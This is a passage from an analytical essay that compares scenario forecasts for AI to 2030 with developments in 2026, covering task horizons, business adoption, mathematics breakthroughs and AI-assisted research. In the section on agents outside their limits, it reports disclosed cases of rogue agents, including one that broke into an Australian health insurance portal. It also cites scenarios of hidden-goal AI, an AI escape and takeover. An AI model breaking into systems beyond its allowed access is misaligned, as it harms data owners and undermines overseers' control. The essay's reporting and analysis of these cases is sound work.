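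The reply addresses the charge that AI has had little effect, but it doesn't help readers separate what the team wants from what it expects. The team could do that by marking each major event as desired, tolerated or merely expected. Probabilities would help only partly. The team's estimate of a 3% to 15% chance that governments attempt Plan A is a forecast about politics, and the team published the plan to persuade governments to try it.

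### What published code lets outsiders check

titotal needed no access to the AI Futures Project's staff to find the error in the research speed-up. Anyone could run the code backwards, compare the result with history and trace the mismatch to a particular line. Anyone could also change the 10% and see how far the date moved. Comparing the code with the written description showed where the forecasters had replaced a calculation with their own judgement. The team could then measure what each correction was worth, so the argument ended with a figure of nine months instead of a general loss of confidence.

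Readers can check less in a purely verbal scenario. They can notice that two scores conflict or that an ending contradicts its own premises. But if the office writes that lost wages cancel nearly all the benefit of higher productivity, outsiders cannot work out how much spending by the rich would reverse that result. Reviewers can only say whether they find the claim plausible.

A forecast's code can't show that its inputs are true, and a precise date from 300 lines of code may give people more confidence than the guesses behind it justify. Few readers will run the code, so publishing it helps only if someone like titotal is patient enough to examine it and the authors are willing to answer.

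Checking a scenario does not always require a full simulation. Hobbs and colleagues printed the starting horizons, doubling times and rules behind the OECD's extrapolations, so anyone with a spreadsheet can recalculate them. The British office could do the same for its economic scenarios by publishing the adoption rates, job losses and spending patterns it assumes in each. A treasury official could then change the assumed spending of asset owners in Take-Off and see whether the boom still happens.

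## How the scenarios compare with each other and with events

The British, OECD and CFG sets all look ahead to about 2030, so a planner can compare them line by line, but their writers finished at different times. CFG stopped adding new developments in April 2025, Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. AI changed so much in those 14 months that some of the differences below reflect when a team wrote rather than what it believed.

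| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowest case** | Progress slows after 2028 | Progress stops soon after 2025 | Progress levels off during 2026 |
| **Fastest case** | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029 | AI matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work by 2030 | AI almost fully automates AI research by mid-2028, and superintelligence follows |
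| **Tasks in 2030, slowest** | Digital tasks that take a person days | Short, clearly defined tasks that take a person hours | Narrow jobs such as coding and bookkeeping |
| **Tasks in 2030, fastest** | Goals of any length | Almost any professional task on a computer | Running whole organisations |
| **Jobs** | From losses among junior staff to unemployment above recession levels | Not covered | From people working with cheap tools to an economy that needs few workers |
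| **Misuse and loss of control** | From attacks that defences mostly contain to an AI with hidden goals in charge of critical systems | Not covered | From manageable cybercrime to an AI takeover in 2032 |
| **Concentration of power** | From many competing suppliers to two American companies, or one partnership with the US government | Only as an influence on the speed of progress | From cheap local models to five dominant American companies, or one national champion each in the US and China |

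### Agreement on offices, disagreement on power

All three teams think AI could plausibly match or surpass experts at nearly all mental work by 2030. They also expect office work to change before physical work such as construction. In the OECD's fastest class of scenarios, robots are still worse than people at most jobs. In CFG's Takeoff, factories start mass-producing humanoid robots only at the end of 2029, when AI can already do most desk work.

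The teams give different reasons for the delay. The OECD's experts point to a shortage of training data and CFG to inadequate software, while the Government Office for Science expects liability, reliability and price to hold robots back. The reason matters because a government can change liability law but can do much less about a shortage of data.

Another similarity between the British and CFG sets is that slow progress can be dangerous. Both include a future in which AI never comes close to superintelligence, but criminals strip the safeguards from open-weight models and attack businesses and public services.

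The scenarios differ on whether slow progress spreads power. In both slow British scenarios, suppliers compete on price and open-weight models nearly catch up with the best. In CFG's Big AI, progress is also gradual, but five American companies dominate because they control cloud computing, phone software and office programs, and customers stay because leaving is expensive. A competition authority should probably test its plans against Big AI as well as the British set, since this kind of dominance can arise without a breakthrough in AI.

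In Big AI, the White House drafts limits on powerful open-weight models during 2026, an important point on which the scenario has not matched events. The Government Office for Science reported in June that American policy encouraged the release of such models and that open models were only about three months behind closed ones. The scenario's other cause, control of the products people already use, doesn't depend on those limits.

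### The slowest case

The scenarios differ most in their slowest case. Hobbs and colleagues allow for AI in 2030 that is about as capable as in 2025. In CFG's Plateau, progress levels off during 2026, although in one of the two endings a huge training run revives it in 2027. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, progress continues until 2028, and even the lowest capability score is defined as substantially better than the AI of June 2026.

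Part of this disagreement is over what counts as more capable AI. The British office argues that if research slowed, developers could still gain capability by finding new ways to build existing systems into products. In the OECD's stall, AI in 2030 is also easier to use and part of more applications, but the OECD team doesn't count this as a gain in capability. Slow Burn also assumes real advances that the OECD's stall lacks, such as a basic ability to learn after release.

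The OECD's slowest class of scenarios, a stall at the level of 2025, had already failed on one measure, the software task horizon, when the OECD published its paper in February 2026. In that class, the horizon doubles once more, to about four hours, and stays there until 2030. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the British figure for February 2026 is 12 hours.

CFG's Plateau did little better. In the story, progress has "further plateaued" by late 2026 because good data and money have run short. In reality, the task horizon reached about a working week that November, and the IMF still expected the investment boom to end in the future. Plateau was more accurate about products, correctly describing coding agents as routine in software teams by mid-2026.

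A stall could still begin now, but it would start from the AI of late 2026. Anyone using the OECD set today should therefore raise the scores in its slowest class before testing a policy against it.

### Three months or seven

The British figures for AI task horizons, meaning the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, are 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. These figures imply a doubling about every three months, but the Government Office for Science also cites a doubling time of seven months.

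METR's measurements support both figures, for different periods. Seven months is the average since 2019, which combines slow growth up to early 2024 with much faster growth since. At that average pace, the best horizon would have doubled about ten times between early 2019 and early 2025, when it was around 50 minutes. The rise from 4 minutes to 50 makes up three to four of those doublings and took only about a year. The others took five years, or roughly nine months each. This is a rough reconstruction, because METR fits a line through many models instead of joining two points.

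Measurement error can't explain the gap. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 0.4 to 4.2 times the central estimate. If the February figure were equally uncertain, the true horizon could be between 4.5 and 51 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.8 to 2.4 months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about 39 minutes by February 2026, far below that range.

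The faster pace has more or less held. The increase from 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 40 hours in November 2026 is 600-fold, or 9.2 doublings in 32 months. That is one doubling every three and a half months, close to the 3.6 months that The Information reported. There is no clear sign of further acceleration. The step from 12 hours to 40 took nine months, which is slower than before, but "about a working week" is too imprecise to show a slowdown.

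The office also says that the seven-month doubling time applies "across many domains". The OECD's table of seven kinds of task doesn't support this. Doubling times in the table range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving, and only software has a doubling time of seven months.

The choice between the two rates affects when AI would reach the middle British trajectory, in which it completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, two doublings above the November 2026 level. AI would reach that level in mid-2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and in early 2028 if it doubled every seven. Both dates are well before 2030, at least for software tasks at a 50% success rate, though a system that fails half the time is not yet a replacement for an employee.

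### The OECD's curves after one year

The same problem affected the OECD's extrapolations. Hobbs and colleagues started from a software horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then varied the later doublings. The earlier formulas show what each class implied for November 2026, 13 months after the evidence for the extrapolations ended.

| Class | Software horizon expected in November 2026 | When the class reaches 40 hours |
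|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | Never |
| Slows | 7.4 hours | Mid-2029 |
| Continues | 8.3 hours | Early 2028 |
| Accelerates | 8.8 hours | Late 2027 |

The actual figure is about 40 hours, more than four times the figure in the fastest class. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and added much longer ones in November, so these changes may account for some of the rise. But even if they had tripled the later figure, the true horizon would still be above every curve.

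This doesn't prove that AI is in the accelerating class, because a constant doubling time of about three months would give the same result. The paper's error was in the starting pace. Its most careful distinction, between doubling times that shorten and those that lengthen, has made almost no difference so far, because the slowing, continuing and accelerating curves differ by less than an hour and a half after 13 months. A four-month doubling time, which METR's comparison of domains had already suggested for recent software progress, would have given nearly 22 hours.

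Software is also a favourable case. The fastest class of scenarios includes systems that learn continually, manage lasting relationships and revise their own goals, so software alone does not show that AI has overtaken that class in general.

### New ideas in mathematics

Slow Burn assumes that AI in 2030 will still be limited at "producing novel insights". AI passed this limit in mathematics a few months after publication. As Todd noted when comparing forecasts with events, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

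In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed exotic spheres, which are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the main result. Mathematicians had looked for such spaces for decades, so finding them almost certainly counts as a novel insight.

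In mathematics, the AI of late 2026 already belongs in the Government Office for Science's middle trajectory, where AI far outperforms experts. A defender of Slow Burn could answer that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, and the Office does expect AI to excel in such fields even in its slowest trajectory. But its examples for that trajectory are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it adds mathematics only in the middle one. The AI of late 2026 also exceeds the OECD's slowing class, in which AI in 2030 reasons about mathematics at the level of a researcher.

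The defence is stronger for other subjects. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. It is harder for a computer to grade the choice of a question or an explanation of why a result matters than to grade a solution. Slow Burn would be more accurate if its limit applied only to insights that no program can check.

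### Open-ended work

In the slowest British trajectory, AI also struggles with open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer and call for judgement. This assumption has held so far, as no model met the staff standard in Epoch AI's November 2026 trial. Hong reports average grades of about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the work was often respectable. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

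The models had the faults one would expect from Slow Burn. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that having a model check its own report would not solve the problem.

Evidence from paid work is less favourable to Slow Burn. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI still fails on most projects, but another year of similar gains would leave few failures.

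How well AI performs depends greatly on how fully the task is described. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the best AI's work as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. At about the same time, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Those projects also come with a client's brief, so they are less open-ended than much of a manager's work. AI seems to be progressing gradually from well-specified tasks to vaguer ones, and Epoch's tasks are vaguer than most freelance work.

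Neither result can confirm Slow Burn, because its assumed ceiling is for 2030 and AI could still exceed it before then. The limit on open-ended work has held through 2026, with more than three years still to go. A department that relies on this limit, for instance by assuming that policy analysts will keep their jobs, should watch these two tests closely.

### A quarter of businesses

Businesses have changed much less than AI has. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms used it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

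Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees reported using AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The two kinds of survey are compatible because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones and employ far more people each, and because some employees use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

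AI use has not yet had much effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weak evidence about productivity, since competition may force firms to pass the gains on to customers, but it suggests that few firms have reorganised around AI.

The pattern closely resembles adoption in Slow Burn, where finance, technology and professional services lead and most other organisations hold back, but it does not rule out the other scenarios. British business use of AI has more than doubled since late 2023, and at that rate about half of firms would use it by the end of 2028. That would meet the assumption in Augmented Growth that around half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030. Transformation Economy requires much more, because its firms hand whole projects to AI, and a survey question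 about "use" can't measure that change.

The assumptions about jobs are harder to test. The office notes that hiring has slowed more for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but that there is little robust evidence that AI caused this. The large job losses in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin only in 2029, so their absence in 2026 doesn't count against either scenario.

### Fast capability with slow adoption

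In 2026, AI progressed faster than any OECD curve projected, while three-quarters of businesses did not use it. This combination of high capability and low adoption is missing from the British set, but it describes the direction of events better than four of the five scenarios do.

It describes the level slightly less well. On the office's scales, the AI of late 2026 would score above 1 for mathematics and perhaps about 1 for software, but less for reliability and for learning after release. Adoption would score 1 at most. The nearest scenario is Slow Burn, which scores 1 for both capability and adoption, and much of what it describes for 2030 has arrived four years early. If progress stopped now, Slow Burn would be a fair guide to the rest of the decade. If progress continues and firms remain slow to adopt AI, the result will be a combination of higher capability and low adoption that none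 of the British scenarios covers.

Whether firms remain slow depends on why they are slow now. They may just need time to test new systems, retrain staff and rewrite contracts, since the models that can do a week's work are only months old. The office expects competition to shorten this delay, because firms that replace expensive labour with cheap AI should take business from those that don't. If this is right, adoption will rise steeply before 2030 and the combination will prove temporary.

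Other obstacles could last longer. The office cites research in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated higher. Laws may require a person to sign off a diagnosis or an audit. Epoch's trial suggests that if AI does 80% of a job well and someone has to find the faulty 20%, much of the saving disappears. Better AI would remove this last obstacle but not the other two.

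The other sets come closer to the missing combination of rapid technical progress and slow adoption. Hobbs and colleagues state in both of their faster classes that technical breakthroughs could coincide with slow public adoption and falling acceptance, but they don't describe such a world. CFG describes two such worlds. In Unstable Pause, governments forbid companies to release their best models, and in Multipolar World, they restrict commercial use because they can't distinguish it from military training. Political decisions slow adoption in both. In 2026, by contrast, the tools were on sale and most businesses had not bought them, so a government that wanted faster adoption would need training and clearer liability rules more than a treaty.

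### Agents outside their limits

The sets differ on how capable AI must be before people can lose control of it. CFG excluded unaligned AI that is too weak to automate AI research, because such AI would do less harm. In the British scenario Open Frontier, however, operators sometimes lose control of quite limited systems.

Events in 2026 support the British assumption. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one agent broke into an Australian health insurance data portal in June. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

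The closest fictional event is Nova's escape in CFG's Diplomacy, set in late 2027. Nothing in the Australian case went that far. The real incidents happened more than a year earlier, had milder effects, and involved systems that had not automated AI research. CFG was right that weaker AI does less harm, but an interior ministry still needs a plan for the harm it does.

### Google's two statements

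The fastest scenarios all depend on AI speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind made two statements about this in autumn 2026 that seem at first to conflict. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports the October statement, in which the laboratory said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to additional computing power and organisational investment.

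In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the remark, which he did not support with a measurement.

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. Releases could also become more frequent while each one brings a smaller improvement. The October statement is still the better evidence, because it relies on an index and a count of code changes, while an executive who praises self-improvement in an interview is also promoting a product.

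The count of code changes shows why automated programming need not transform research. If AI removed all human work from the 12% of changes that needed no person and left the others as slow as before, programming would speed up by about 14% (1/0.88). The real figure is surely higher, since AI also saves time on changes that a person only steers. But programming is only part of research, and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

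CFG's Takeoff allows for this limit. In its scenario, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because companies can run only so many experiments at once. Lifland and colleagues calculated a similar factor of 1.7 for Anthropic, which is the best available estimate for a real company. Google reported no significant speed-up, so Takeoff's assumption may fit one leading company and not another.

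If events in 2026 match Takeoff, that is little evidence that the rest of the scenario will follow, because AI also makes research 50% faster by early 2026 in Big AI. The two scenarios diverge only in 2027, when AI triples the pace of research in Takeoff but not in Big AI. The British Take-Off is even harder to test at this stage, because its AI surpasses experts only from 2029.

Even then, present measurements may not be good enough to distinguish the two CFG scenarios. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, which includes both the 1.5 in Big AI and the tripling in Takeoff. Governments that want an early warning would need the leading laboratories to publish the same measures regularly, such as how much computing power and staff time each gain in capability required. Google's index and its count of code changes would be a reasonable start.
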